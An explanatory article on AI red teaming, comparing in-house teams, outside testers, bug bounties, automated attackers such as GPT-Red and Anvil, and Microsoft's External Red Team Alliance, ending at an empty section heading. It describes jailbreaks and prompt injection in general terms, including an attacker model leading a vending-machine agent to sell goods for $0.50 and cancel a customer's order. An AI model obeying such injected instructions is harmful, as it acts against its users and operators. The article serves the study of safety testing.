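# External red-team alliances and research grants in AI safety evaluation

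## What in-house and outside safety testing are

AI safety testing examines whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether the protections against its misuse hold, and how it behaves when nobody is trying to trick it. The companies that develop the models do most of this work themselves, using in-house teams of employees who test what their employer builds or deploys. Everyone else who tests the models is an outside evaluator, including academics, specialist firms, government institutes, freelance experts and hobbyists. Many of them accept money or free credits from the developer, and some work under contracts that limit what they may examine and publish. In July 2026, Microsoft added another arrangement, the External Red Team Alliance, which began with gifts to 18 university labs. How much outsiders find and how freely they can judge a company that pays them depend a good deal on the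 terms of these arrangements.

### Evaluations and red teaming

A safety evaluation is a test with a fixed procedure. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, scores the answers by a rule settled beforehand, and gets a number that other people can reproduce and compare across models. To test a cooking assistant, for example, an evaluator might write 500 requests from people with a nut allergy and count how many of the suggested dishes contain nuts.

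Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. A red teamer testing the same cooking assistant makes up her own requests instead of working through a list. She might pose as a chef, switch to Welsh halfway through, or mention the allergy once and then chat about desserts for an hour until the assistant suggests baklava. If that works, she has found a flaw that the 500 requests may well have missed. She still does not know how often it would affect ordinary users, which somebody has to measure separately.

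In practice the two overlap. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming broadly enough to cover much of both, as people or AI exploring a new system's potential risks in a structured way. OpenAI staff can also check the examples red teamers find in a campaign (OpenAI's word for one scoped round of testing), turn them into automated evaluations, and run those on later models.

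Software also carries out some of the attacks. In research that OpenAI released at the same time, a version of GPT-4 generated goals for an attacker, such as getting advice on how to steal a car, and a second model learned by trial and error to get that advice from ChatGPT. The training rewarded the second model for succeeding and gave it an extra reward for attacks unlike its earlier ones. Without that extra reward, automated attackers tend to repeat a known attack or produce new ones that don't work.

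In *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, a July 2024 article for Microsoft's news site, Ray traces the term "red team" to Cold War exercises in which the US Defense Department had red teams play the Soviets and blue teams play the United States and its allies. Computer-security specialists borrowed the term a few decades ago for colleagues who attack their own organisation's systems.

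### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Testers can examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, or how it tends to behave. A reassuring result on one is weak evidence about the others.

Capability determines how much there is to worry about. A model that refuses to write code that breaks into a company's network may still be able to write it. Testers who want to measure capability therefore prefer a version with the protections switched off.

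Safeguards are the refusals a developer trains into a model, the filters on what users type and what the model returns, monitoring, and account bans. A prompt that gets past them is a jailbreak. As OpenAI points out, testing an early model without safeguards can help assess new risks but will not necessarily expose gaps in the safeguards the company plans to add. The model therefore needs to be tested both with and without safeguards.

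Microsoft did so with MAI-Image-1, a text-to-image model it launched in autumn 2025. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team first tested the raw model without external filters and found that toxic or adversarial prompts could produce a limited set of harmful images. The team then added classifiers, which are small automated filters that screen both the request and the finished image, and tested the combined system with its own collection of hostile prompts. A few mild or ambiguous cases got through, so the team added more detectors and tested again on a public benchmarking platform. Microsoft describes the results with phrases like "small subset" and gives no failure rates, which makes them hard to compare with anyone else's.

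*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a set of 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) gave a violating answer to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model did so on less than 16%, and the two most resistant on less than 1%. All three writers work at Scale AI, a company that sells services to AI developers, so they have an interest in making such tests look necessary. A model could score zero violations by refusing everything, yet most people who ask an AI for security help are defending a network, so Oathout and colleagues sensibly count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too. The violation rates measure how readily a model complies, not how well it can hack, and a model in the under-1% group may be more capable of hacking than the one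 that scored 44%.

Behaviour is what the model does when nobody is attacking it. In a mild example from MAI-Image-1, the prompt "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce a picture of children, though the prompt did not mention any. Microsoft treated this as a minor child-safety risk and tightened a filter threshold, accepting that the filter would also block some innocent pictures. Such tendencies are hard to test because the same prompt gives different results on different days. For the successor, MAI-Image-2, reviewers checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand, and the few doubtful ones appeared sporadically, in no predictable pattern.

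The stakes are higher with agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Before releasing Copilot Cowork, which can send a user's emails and manage their calendar, Microsoft tested, among other things, whether it kept to its assigned task.

### Microsoft's AI Red Team

Microsoft's team is a reasonable example of an in-house operation, partly because the company has published more about it than most. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the team in 2018 with cybersecurity experts, following the traditional model. Forough Poursabzi was leading separate research at Microsoft into whether generative AI could do harm through biased or false output, with or without an attacker. According to Ray, the two groups decided they would be stronger together, and the merged team took on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others.

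The team is separate from the people who build the products. It passes any problem it finds to a measurement team, which works out how serious the threat is, and other groups then deal with it. This separation keeps engineers from judging the safety of their own work, but the testers still work for the company whose products they test.

Siva Kumar described the team himself in April 2025, in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*. Team members were fluent in 17 languages, from Flemish to Telugu, and 95% of them spoke more than one. (Ray had reported the same 17 languages nine months earlier.) Their expertise ranged from bioweapons to social psychology, and they included military veterans and people who had been in prison. By April 2025, the team had tested every flagship model on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and every flagship version of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

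The published counts of the team's work need dates, because they measure different things:

- By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products, Microsoft reported in January 2025. That is a running total.
- In 2024 alone it carried out 67 operations, according to the technology news site DIGIT, which took the figure from Microsoft's transparency report of 2025.
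- In 2025 it carried out more than 100, which Microsoft describes as 1.5 times the year before. This is the newest figure, and it fits with the 67.

A hundred operations is a small number compared with the nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features that Microsoft reviewed before release between July 2025 and June 2026. The periods overlap only in part and a single operation can cover several products, but the red team cannot attack everything the company ships. It concentrates on new technology and high-impact uses. Product teams' tests and standardised measurements cover the rest.

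Some of the team's findings have little to do with AI. Microsoft describes one case in which a video-processing application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, with a well-known flaw that an attacker could use to gain wider privileges on the system. In another case, the team tricked a model that reads images by hiding instructions in the input. The team has also studied how chatbots respond to users in distress, where no attacker is involved.

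Google, Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA, like Microsoft, had AI red teams by October 2023, according to the seminar notice for Stanford HAI's *A Few Useful Lessons about AI Red Teaming* (2023).

### How outsiders take part

Outside testers work with companies under very different arrangements, and one company may use most of them at once. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms with general red-teaming expertise, and with eight specialist firms and government institutes on severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It also has agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the two governments' testing bodies. The American agreement includes joint work on test methods, which Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* compares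 to checking whether a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes work.

The sums can be small. Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington, one of the 18 in the External Red Team Alliance, received a gift of $25,000, as Pistorius (2026) reported for the university. The categories also overlap. In one call for research proposals, Microsoft required applicants to submit a budget, as for a project grant, but paid the winners with an unrestricted gift. It offered them no non-public data and expected open results.

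The table gives typical terms. Individual agreements depart from them, sometimes a long way.

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the outsider owes | Access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The developer | No set deliverables | None by default beyond public products | The researchers |
| Project grant | A developer, a foundation or a pooled fund | The work in the proposal, often with reports | Often only what is public | The researchers, usually openly |
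| Paid expert network | The developer, by the hour or task | Testing on topics the developer picks | Often unreleased versions | Mainly the developer |
| Contracted assessor | Usually the developer | An agreed test and a report | Unreleased versions, as the contract provides | The developer; the assessor within the contract |
| Free credits | The developer, in usage instead of cash | Research within the programme's terms | The public service | The researchers |
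| Bug bounty | The developer, per qualifying flaw | A report that meets the rules | Usually the public product | The finder, when the rules allow |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | Feedback to the developer | Often unreleased versions | The institute, within its agreement |

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a qualifying flaw, but it can also include access to a company's staff. When Microsoft doubled its AI bounties in November 2024, it also offered researchers direct access to the engineers who secure its AI and to its AI Red Team (Microsoft, 2024).

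### From DALL·E 2 to the programmes of 2026

In early 2022, OpenAI brought in outside experts to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. Most red teaming was still manual then, with people typing prompts and writing down what happened.

Microsoft's red team got access to GPT-4 in 2022, before ChatGPT's public release, and found that the tools, procedures and list of known failures it had built up over four years did not work on the model. "In essence, we had to start all over again," Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards) described adversarial testing by more than 50 outside experts. Microsoft tested the chatbot for its Bing search engine, which ran on the same model, largely in-house. According to Microsoft, dozens of specialists from across the company spent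 hundreds of hours probing it before release.

Outside testing drew public attention in the summer of 2023. In July, OpenAI and other leading developers committed to investing further in red teaming, and in August more than 2,500 hackers attacked AI systems at DEF CON, the annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. That event lasted only a weekend, but in September OpenAI set up a more lasting group, the Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid experts it could call on to test successive models.

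By November 2024 OpenAI had a written procedure in which in-house staff set the first testing priorities from what they know of the model, and outside testers later refine or widen them. For o1, a family of models that reason at length before answering, the outside testers tried jailbreaks and prompts about planning real-world attacks. They also looked at the natural sciences and at the model's ability to do AI research. OpenAI acknowledged that findings go out of date as models change, and that a newly discovered jailbreak is useful to criminals if it leaks. It also acknowledged that as models get better at specialist subjects, fewer people can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

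Microsoft gave a reason similar to that last difficulty when it announced its alliance on 27 July 2026. In *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, the company argued that testing for many of the riskiest failures takes specialist, linguistic or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. The alliance paired gifts to university labs, which Microsoft had already made by the time of the announcement, with a network of specialists who would join in red teaming directly. In its transparency report later that year, Microsoft said it was still building the network.

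## Why companies look for testers outside their own staff

Four arguments support using outside testers. They can supply expertise that a company lacks, which is the reason Microsoft gave for its alliance. They may also notice mistakes that insiders have talked themselves into, they are far more numerous, and the public has more reason to believe them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, claims much the same advantages for third-party evaluation under the headings of scale, diversity and independence.

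The four arguments are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Hiring can fix a lack of Yoruba speakers on staff, but not the public's distrust of the company.

### Missing expertise

A short calculation shows how much one specialist can be worth. Suppose a model has a flaw that a given tester finds with probability p in, say, a week of trying. She misses it with probability 1 − p. If n testers with the same p work independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

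1 − (1 − p)^n.

Some flaws are easy to see only for speakers of a particular language. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request in English but grant it in Yoruba. Ten insiders who speak no Yoruba might each have a 1% chance of finding this flaw (p = 0.01), because one of them could stumble on it with a translation tool. Together they would find it with probability 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. If a single Yoruba speaker has p = 0.3, the company would need 36 of the insiders to match her.

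When testers differ, the group's chance of missing the flaw is the product of the testers' individual chances. Adding the Yoruba speaker to the ten insiders raises their chance of finding the flaw from 9.6% to 36.7%, while adding an eleventh insider raises it only to 10.5%. These probabilities are invented, but the Yoruba speaker would still help more than an eleventh insider under most reasonable changes to them.

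The chance that one tester finds a given flaw, p, varies widely in practice. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day red-teaming contest in which 217 active players attempted 11 challenges. About 98% solved the introductory challenge and about 34% solved the last. Almost any player could have found the first flaw alone, so a company doesn't need outside testers for flaws like that. Five typical players working independently would have had about an 87% chance of solving the last challenge between them.

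The company could put the Yoruba speaker on its payroll, but it may need her for only one week a year, and a Tamil-speaking toxicologist the week after. Some expertise is also hard to hire at any price. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, mentions highly specialised or classified areas in which a developer may lack both the skills and the data. Government testers can help in such areas. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the two institutes tested early versions of the company's jailbreak filters and found a range of vulnerabilities. Local knowledge is also scarce. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, whom Microsoft quoted when it announced the alliance, argued that frontier models create new risks particularly in low-resource settings, which few in-house testers know at first hand.

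Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that outsiders bring different skills. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared security reports on Firefox and on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. In both browsers, insiders and outsiders reported significantly different types of flaw.

### When another tester adds nothing

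The formula holds only if the testers are independent. If ten independent testers each have a 30% chance of finding a flaw, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them will find it. Suppose instead that all ten work through the same list of attacks, and the list has a 30% chance of including the attack that exposes the flaw. Then they all find it or all miss it, so their combined chance is still 30%, the same as for a single tester.

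The testers on most real teams miss some, but not all, of the same flaws. If their shared training and tools can expose a given flaw with probability q, and each tester then independently finds it with probability r, a group of n testers has a q × [1 − (1 − r)^n] chance of finding it, which can never exceed q. With q = 0.5 and r = 0.6, each tester has a 30% chance, but a thousand testers together have only about a 50% chance. Outsiders who took the same courses as the in-house team and run the same attack software therefore help about as much as extra staff would.

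Shared instructions can have a similar effect. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and then ran an experiment. They took instructions written for human testers by five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, and adapted them into 45 versions. The same AI attacker, using the same method throughout, followed each version against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

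Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the model under attack, which shifted them by about 1.31. More specific instructions could be less effective. Against the best-guarded of the five models, instructions that asked for "physical harm" in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, while those that named a specific physical harm succeeded about 5% of the time because the narrower requests set off refusals.

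Feffer and colleagues conclude that the people who design a red-team exercise largely decide what it covers. Human testers may follow instructions more loosely than an AI does, so a brief could influence them less. But a company that writes the brief for its outside testers is still likely to pass on some of its blind spots.

### Self-confirmation

People who build a safeguard tend to test it against the attackers they had in mind. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against this self-confirmation as a reason for bringing in outside assessors. The Frontier Model Forum lists errors that reviewers look for in a developer's reasoning, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, arguing in a circle from assumptions nobody has checked, and underrating attackers who use simple tricks.

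An outsider can repeat or review the company's own tests, or run different ones instead. OpenAI chose a review when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so OpenAI first retrained the models for harmful purposes to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, whose comments led it to change the retraining process. It published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting the others.

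This is a fair example of outsiders improving work that an in-house team might otherwise have left alone. But as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, outsiders who only review methods can't catch mistakes made while running the tests. To find those mistakes, outsiders have to run some of the tests themselves.

A separate in-house red team like Microsoft's gives some of the protection that outside testers do, but it probably shares the company's view of what counts as a failure. Outsiders are more likely to question that view, provided they choose their own tests.

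### Scale and bug bounties

Bommasani and colleagues point out that thousands of people are willing to test AI models, far more than any developer employs or contracts. Having many testers matters most when each has only a tiny chance of finding a flaw. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack filters it calls constitutional classifiers and offered $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that works on many different harmful requests. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, nearly 185 people spent roughly 3,000 hours trying, and none found one. A public challenge in 2025 then drew 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, the bounty platform that ran the challenge.

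One universal jailbreak among 339 participants gives an estimate of about 0.003 for p, the chance that a given tester finds one. At that rate, 185 testers would find none 58% of the time, so the first round's failure was weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed. The comparison is rough, since the first round used ten forbidden requests instead of the eight levels and the participants differed in skill, but it shows why "nobody broke it" means little without the number of people who tried. The number of hours they spent is also useful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a successor system resisted universal jailbreaks through more than 1,700 hours of human red teaming, and compares systems by the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities.

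Software companies have much longer experience with crowds of testers. Netscape pioneered the bug bounty in 1995, and by the 2010s there was enough data to measure how finds fall off. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne. (The title is a maxim of open-source programmers: if enough people look at the code, every bug will be easy for somebody.)

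Within one programme, the frequency of a researcher's kth find fell quickly, roughly as k^−1.85, so a second find would be about 28% as frequent as a first, and a tenth about 1.4%. The programme's overall rate of new finds also fell with its age, t, roughly as t^−0.4, so at ten times the age the rate would be about 40% of what it was. But total finds grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, as that number to the power of 1.10, so twice as many researchers brought about 2.1 times as many finds.

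These results fit together if each person soon runs out of flaws that their own skills can uncover, while a newcomer brings different skills and starts again at k = 1. Maillart and colleagues therefore favour recruiting newcomers over relying on the same people, but they caution that a larger crowd can overload the staff who handle its reports. The exponents describe software from the 2010s and may not carry over to AI. A patched bug usually stays patched, whereas retraining a model can bring back old weaknesses or create new ones, so AI systems may run out of flaws more slowly.

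Some people doubt that the main benefit of outside testing is the number of testers. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*, Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, calls the belief in "many eyes" convenient but untrue. According to another comment in the article, the top bounty hunters are orders of magnitude more productive than newcomers. Both claims are compatible with the HackerOne data, because newcomers can add a lot in total even if most of them find nothing.

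If a few people do most of the work, a company will want to keep them. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses three proposals for keeping them: invitation-only programmes, payments that rise with each valid report, and grants that pay talented researchers even when they find no bugs. Trail of Bits, which is itself a code-auditing company, remarks that this differs little from hiring a consulting firm.

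### Public trust

A company with the expertise to test its model thoroughly may still find a danger and keep quiet about it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled future global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. More skilled staff would have made no difference, because the company's researchers had already made the projections.

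*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) argues that independent experts strengthen trust in test results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. Much of this benefit depends on how independent the testers are, and definitions of independence differ. OpenAI uses "third party" for assessors whom it offers to pay and who sign non-disclosure agreements. Bommasani and colleagues call contractors second parties, and attribute the benefits of independence only to evaluators with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. They also want the public to know how much time and access an outside evaluator had, whether the developer paid the evaluator, and whether the evaluator was free to disclose its findings.

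An outside tester's approval is informative only if its disapproval could also have become public. Companies have their own reasons to want this approval. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that verified safety practices could reduce a developer's legal liability, and that companies might start to compete on safety once outsiders can compare them. The argument that outside testing builds public trust is persuasive up to a point, but it rests more on history and reasoning than on measurements of what the public believes.

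### What outsiders cost

Outside testers know the system less well than staff do. In-house testers can ask an engineer why a filter behaves oddly, while an outsider may spend days working it out and then report something the company already knows. Giving outsiders more information solves this but reduces secrecy. According to the Frontier Model Forum, fully repeating a developer's tests can require near-identical models, exact prompts and technical infrastructure that the developer is reluctant to share. To protect its secrets, OpenAI approves its assessors' publications in advance, but this weakens the argument that outside testing builds trust. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* shows that outside test set-ups can also bring security risks.

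Sorting reports also takes staff time. Of the 25,358 valid security reports that Atefi and colleagues collected for Chromium, 3,905 were duplicates. For Firefox it was 1,262 of 6,066, or about one in five. Somebody had to read each duplicate, and these counts leave out invalid reports. Duplicates tended to arrive soon after the first report, which suggests that many people find the same limited set of easy flaws at around the same time, while harder ones can stay hidden for a long time. A company that accepts reports from anyone should therefore expect to receive repeated reports of the easy flaws.

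### Whether AI can replace the outsiders

A company that lacks scale in its testing can now get much of it from automated attackers. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker trained alongside a set of defending models. It earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks while still finishing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did.

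OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers at prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that a model reads. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and got it to sell expensive goods for $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

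Anthropic made Anvil public in autumn 2026. It uses the company's Claude models to search for jailbreaks and, according to Skye and Eam's *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (2026), to design better safeguards. In tests of biological safeguards, it found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 combinations and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that this took under 48 hours. According to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西, people in one bug bounty on biological safeguards had spent more than seven weeks and 430 hours and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight test questions. In another test, Anvil needed 435 requests to make a model leak a substantial part of its private reasoning, while human experts had needed about 102,200.

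Comparisons of this kind are difficult because open contests mix experts with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that the average human result can therefore understate what a skilled attacker would do. Automated attackers also usually make far more attempts than humans, though Anvil made far fewer. Still, the humans would have to be very unrepresentative to explain a gap of 84% to 13%, and AI is now plainly better than most people at these particular tasks.

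Human testers used to be more original than automated ones. As late as January 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement* described manual red teaming as critical for discovering new kinds of attack. Half a year later, OpenAI reported that an early version of GPT-Red had by itself found a new class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

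Variety is a better reason to keep people involved. Repeated runs of one AI attacker tend to follow similar approaches, so a hundred runs probably cover less than a hundred independent testers would. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs, in which Google's Gemini Flash-Lite fully broke into the target in 85% of its attempts. But it always attacked the web application first and never reused a stolen password on another service, so it could miss any route that required reusing a password.

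People and AI also struggle with different things. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 AI set-ups on the challenges from a live hacking contest. The best would have come second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Some challenges that were hard for the AI agents were manageable for humans, and vice versa. The two can also work together. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study with 11 participants, an AI rewrote attacks from the viewpoint of invented characters. Even unrealistic characters gave people ideas they would not have had alone, and participants who kept editing the AI's suggestions tended to succeed more often.

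Of the four arguments for outsiders, automation most weakens the one about scale, because a company with GPT-Red can generate plenty of attacks. It also weakens the example of the Yoruba speaker, because current models can write attacks in many languages, although judging which answers would do harm in Lagos probably still takes local knowledge. Self-confirmation is harder to fix with automation. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.6 Sol now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That score is impressive, but an attacker with a different origin would be a harder test. Automation also does little to build trust, because people who doubt a company's own testers have little reason to prefer its own AI. OpenAI intends to keep using human and third-party red teamers alongside GPT-Red, which it reserves for internal use.

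## Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026, the same day as several products that automate security work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* (2026). At a launch event that day, the company presented Project Perception, a system in which some AI agents look for ways to attack a customer's computers, others judge which weaknesses matter, and others make repairs. It also presented an AI model for finding software flaws and a research group called the FORGE Lab. Microsoft had hired Team Atlanta to lead the lab after the team won the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

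Microsoft brought in outside expertise by hiring Team Atlanta, whose work it can direct, and by funding 18 university labs without, it says, wanting to direct their work.

The alliance consists of those gifts and the specialist network. Microsoft describes it as a formal global extension of its AI Red Team. That description fits the specialists better than the labs, because the specialists would do red teaming with Microsoft, while labs that receive gifts are not required to test anything.

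### The university labs

Two universities have confirmed receiving gifts. According to NYU (2026), one went to New York University's Alignment Research Group, led by Sam Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren. The group studies language models, with attention to the longer-term effects of deploying highly capable AI. The other went to Emily Tseng's Sociotechnical Safety Lab at the University of Washington. Tseng studies digital safety and how technologies become part of people's relationships and everyday lives, and she looks for designs that anticipate misuse. She joined the university in spring 2026 after a postdoctoral fellowship at Microsoft Research, where she contributed to the company's AI safety work.

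The University of Toronto and the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras are probably recipients too, but this is less certain. Microsoft's announcement quotes professors Nicolas Papernot of Toronto and Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras. Both praise partnerships like this one, and Ravindran mentions EXTRA by name, but neither says that his university received money. The quotations aren't proof that the universities did, because companies sometimes quote outside experts who have no part in a programme.

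Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the 18 labs are spread over North America, South America, Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia. That description would be true if each continent had three labs, or if North America had 13 and the others had one each. The distribution matters because Microsoft justifies the alliance partly by the need for regional and multilingual knowledge, and one lab in Africa could cover very little of a continent with well over a thousand languages. The two confirmed recipients are both in the United States, and neither describes its work as mainly about languages or regions.

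### How much Microsoft gave

NYU and the University of Washington each received a gift of $25,000. If all 18 labs received the same amount, the total would be $450,000. This estimate may well be too high, because both of the known gifts went to American universities.

In another academic programme, Microsoft set its 2026 stipends by region, at $47,000 for the United States and Canada, $27,000 for Europe and $17,000 for the other places on its list, including India, Japan, Brazil and all of Africa. If EXTRA's gifts followed the same proportions, a European lab would have received about $14,400 and a lab in India or Africa about $9,000. The lowest total for the 18 gifts would then be $200,000, with only NYU and Washington paid at the top rate, one lab at the European rate and the other 15 at the lowest rate.

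The total therefore seems likely to be between $200,000 and $450,000, unless some labs received more than $25,000. Either way, the individual gifts are small. One American fellow in the other programme gets almost twice as much as NYU's group, which has three professors. A gift of $25,000 can pay for a useful amount of computing time or a research assistant for some months, but it won't support a new line of research for long.

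The money could pay for more research in a lab with lower costs. Ravindran suggests that partnerships like EXTRA can widen the impact of work done in smaller academic settings, and a few thousand dollars may well determine whether such a lab can run an experiment at all. If Microsoft did scale its gifts by region, though, it would have reduced that advantage.

Setting up the gifts seems to have taken some effort. The announcement thanks 16 people by name and "many teams" at the universities.

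### New assessments without deliverables

Microsoft says it is "funding the development of new AI safety assessments on six continents." In the same announcement, it says the money is unrestricted because it does not want to direct research towards product requirements or "predefined deliverables." A funder would normally list a new assessment as a deliverable, so the two statements are in tension.

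They are compatible if Microsoft expects the labs to produce assessments but doesn't require them to. A lab could spend its whole gift on interviews about how couples use chatbots and never write a test for an AI model, without breaking any condition Microsoft has published. The recipients describe the gifts about as loosely. NYU's gift supports the group's "ongoing research", and Tseng's supports her work in AI safety, security, alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend) and "other areas of responsible AI development."

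Microsoft can still influence the research by choosing whom to support, and it has less need to require deliverables if it chooses labs already working on its problems. Microsoft says the funded areas reflect problems its red team keeps running into. Of the two areas it describes, one is how people can attack, manipulate or abuse AI systems in real use. The other is how AI can help defenders, which is also the purpose of Project Perception. This overlap doesn't show that Microsoft picked labs to help its products, since much of AI security research falls into these two areas.

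The two confirmed recipients don't fit neatly into either cybersecurity theme. NYU's group works on alignment, and Tseng works on safety in people's everyday lives. Microsoft's announcement also lists alignment failures, misuse and multilingual harms among the problems red teams increasingly have to examine. The funded research is therefore probably broader than the two themes suggest.

Because the gifts support work already under way, it will be hard to tell what they achieved. If the NYU group publishes an excellent new test next year and thanks Microsoft for its support, the acknowledgement will show little more than that the group received the money. The group might have published the same test without the $25,000, perhaps a few months later.

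The gifts are also limited as a safeguard for Microsoft's own models, because no lab has to test one. The 18 gifts are therefore not evidence that any particular model is safe. They may well improve the methods that everyone uses to test AI, which is one of EXTRA's stated aims. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, connects EXTRA with the company's Frontier Governance Framework, its policy for managing the risks of its most capable models. She describes the approach as internal governance combined with outside support.

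### The specialist network

The network addresses the gaps in Microsoft's own expertise more directly than the gifts do. The in-house team's 17 languages, though a lot for one team, are few for a company that sells software worldwide. Microsoft wants the network to include researchers, practitioners and regional experts who know particular languages, cultures, technical fields or kinds of attack.

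A Swahili-speaking nurse, for example, might notice that a chatbot's malaria advice in Swahili is dangerous even though a translation looks harmless. If she belonged to the network, Microsoft could ask her to spend a week looking for similar answers. A gift to a university in Nairobi might lead someone there to study the same problem, but Microsoft could not count on it, especially in the week before a release.

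Microsoft is still building its network, which is at an earlier stage than OpenAI's. The company has not said how many specialists have joined or which systems they have tested.

A professor could perhaps belong to both parts of the alliance. Microsoft lists researchers among the people it wants for the network, and Pistorius mentions opportunities for closer collaboration between the university labs and security practitioners. The gift would leave the professor free to study and publish what she likes, but the testing role might not. If she found a serious flaw while testing an unreleased model, whether she could write about it would probably depend on the terms of that role.

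### Terms that are not public

The announcement and the two universities leave out several terms that an outsider would need in order to judge the alliance:

- How Microsoft chose the labs. Both universities say that it "selected" them, but neither mentions an application, a competition or any criteria. Microsoft has been more open about this elsewhere. For the call described in Microsoft's *Security, Privacy & Cryptography research area*, the one that combined a required budget with an unrestricted gift, applicants had up to seven pages for their proposal. A contribution from the university was welcome but optional.
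- Whether the labs can use models or information that the public can't. Papernot says that partnerships give researchers "access to frontier technology", which may be a hint. He is speaking of partnerships in general, however, and Microsoft does not say that a gift comes with any access.
- How findings reach Microsoft. The announcement praises responsible disclosure, in which somebody who finds a flaw tells the company first and gives it time to make a repair. It does not set up a procedure of this kind for the alliance. A lab that finds a flaw in Copilot could presumably report it in the same way as anyone else, or simply publish it.
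- What the specialists are paid, if anything, and what they must keep secret.

For the labs, some of these gaps may be harmless. A $25,000 gift with no duties attached doesn't need a reporting procedure, and there may be no special access to disclose. The missing selection criteria are more serious, because choosing the recipients is Microsoft's main influence over research it doesn't direct.

Microsoft has been less specific about its external red-team network than about its work with US CAISI, where it says the partners will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for testing. The missing detail matters because people who test a company's systems with its staff need some agreement about access, confidentiality and publication. Microsoft either already has such terms for the network or will have to write them.

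By early December 2026, Microsoft did not appear to have announced further members, a second round of gifts or any findings from the first. Little more than four months had passed, which is a short time for academic research, so the lack of findings was not yet a bad sign. Neither university mentions an end date or a report due to Microsoft, leaving no obvious date by which to expect results.

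## How an unrestricted gift differs from a research contract

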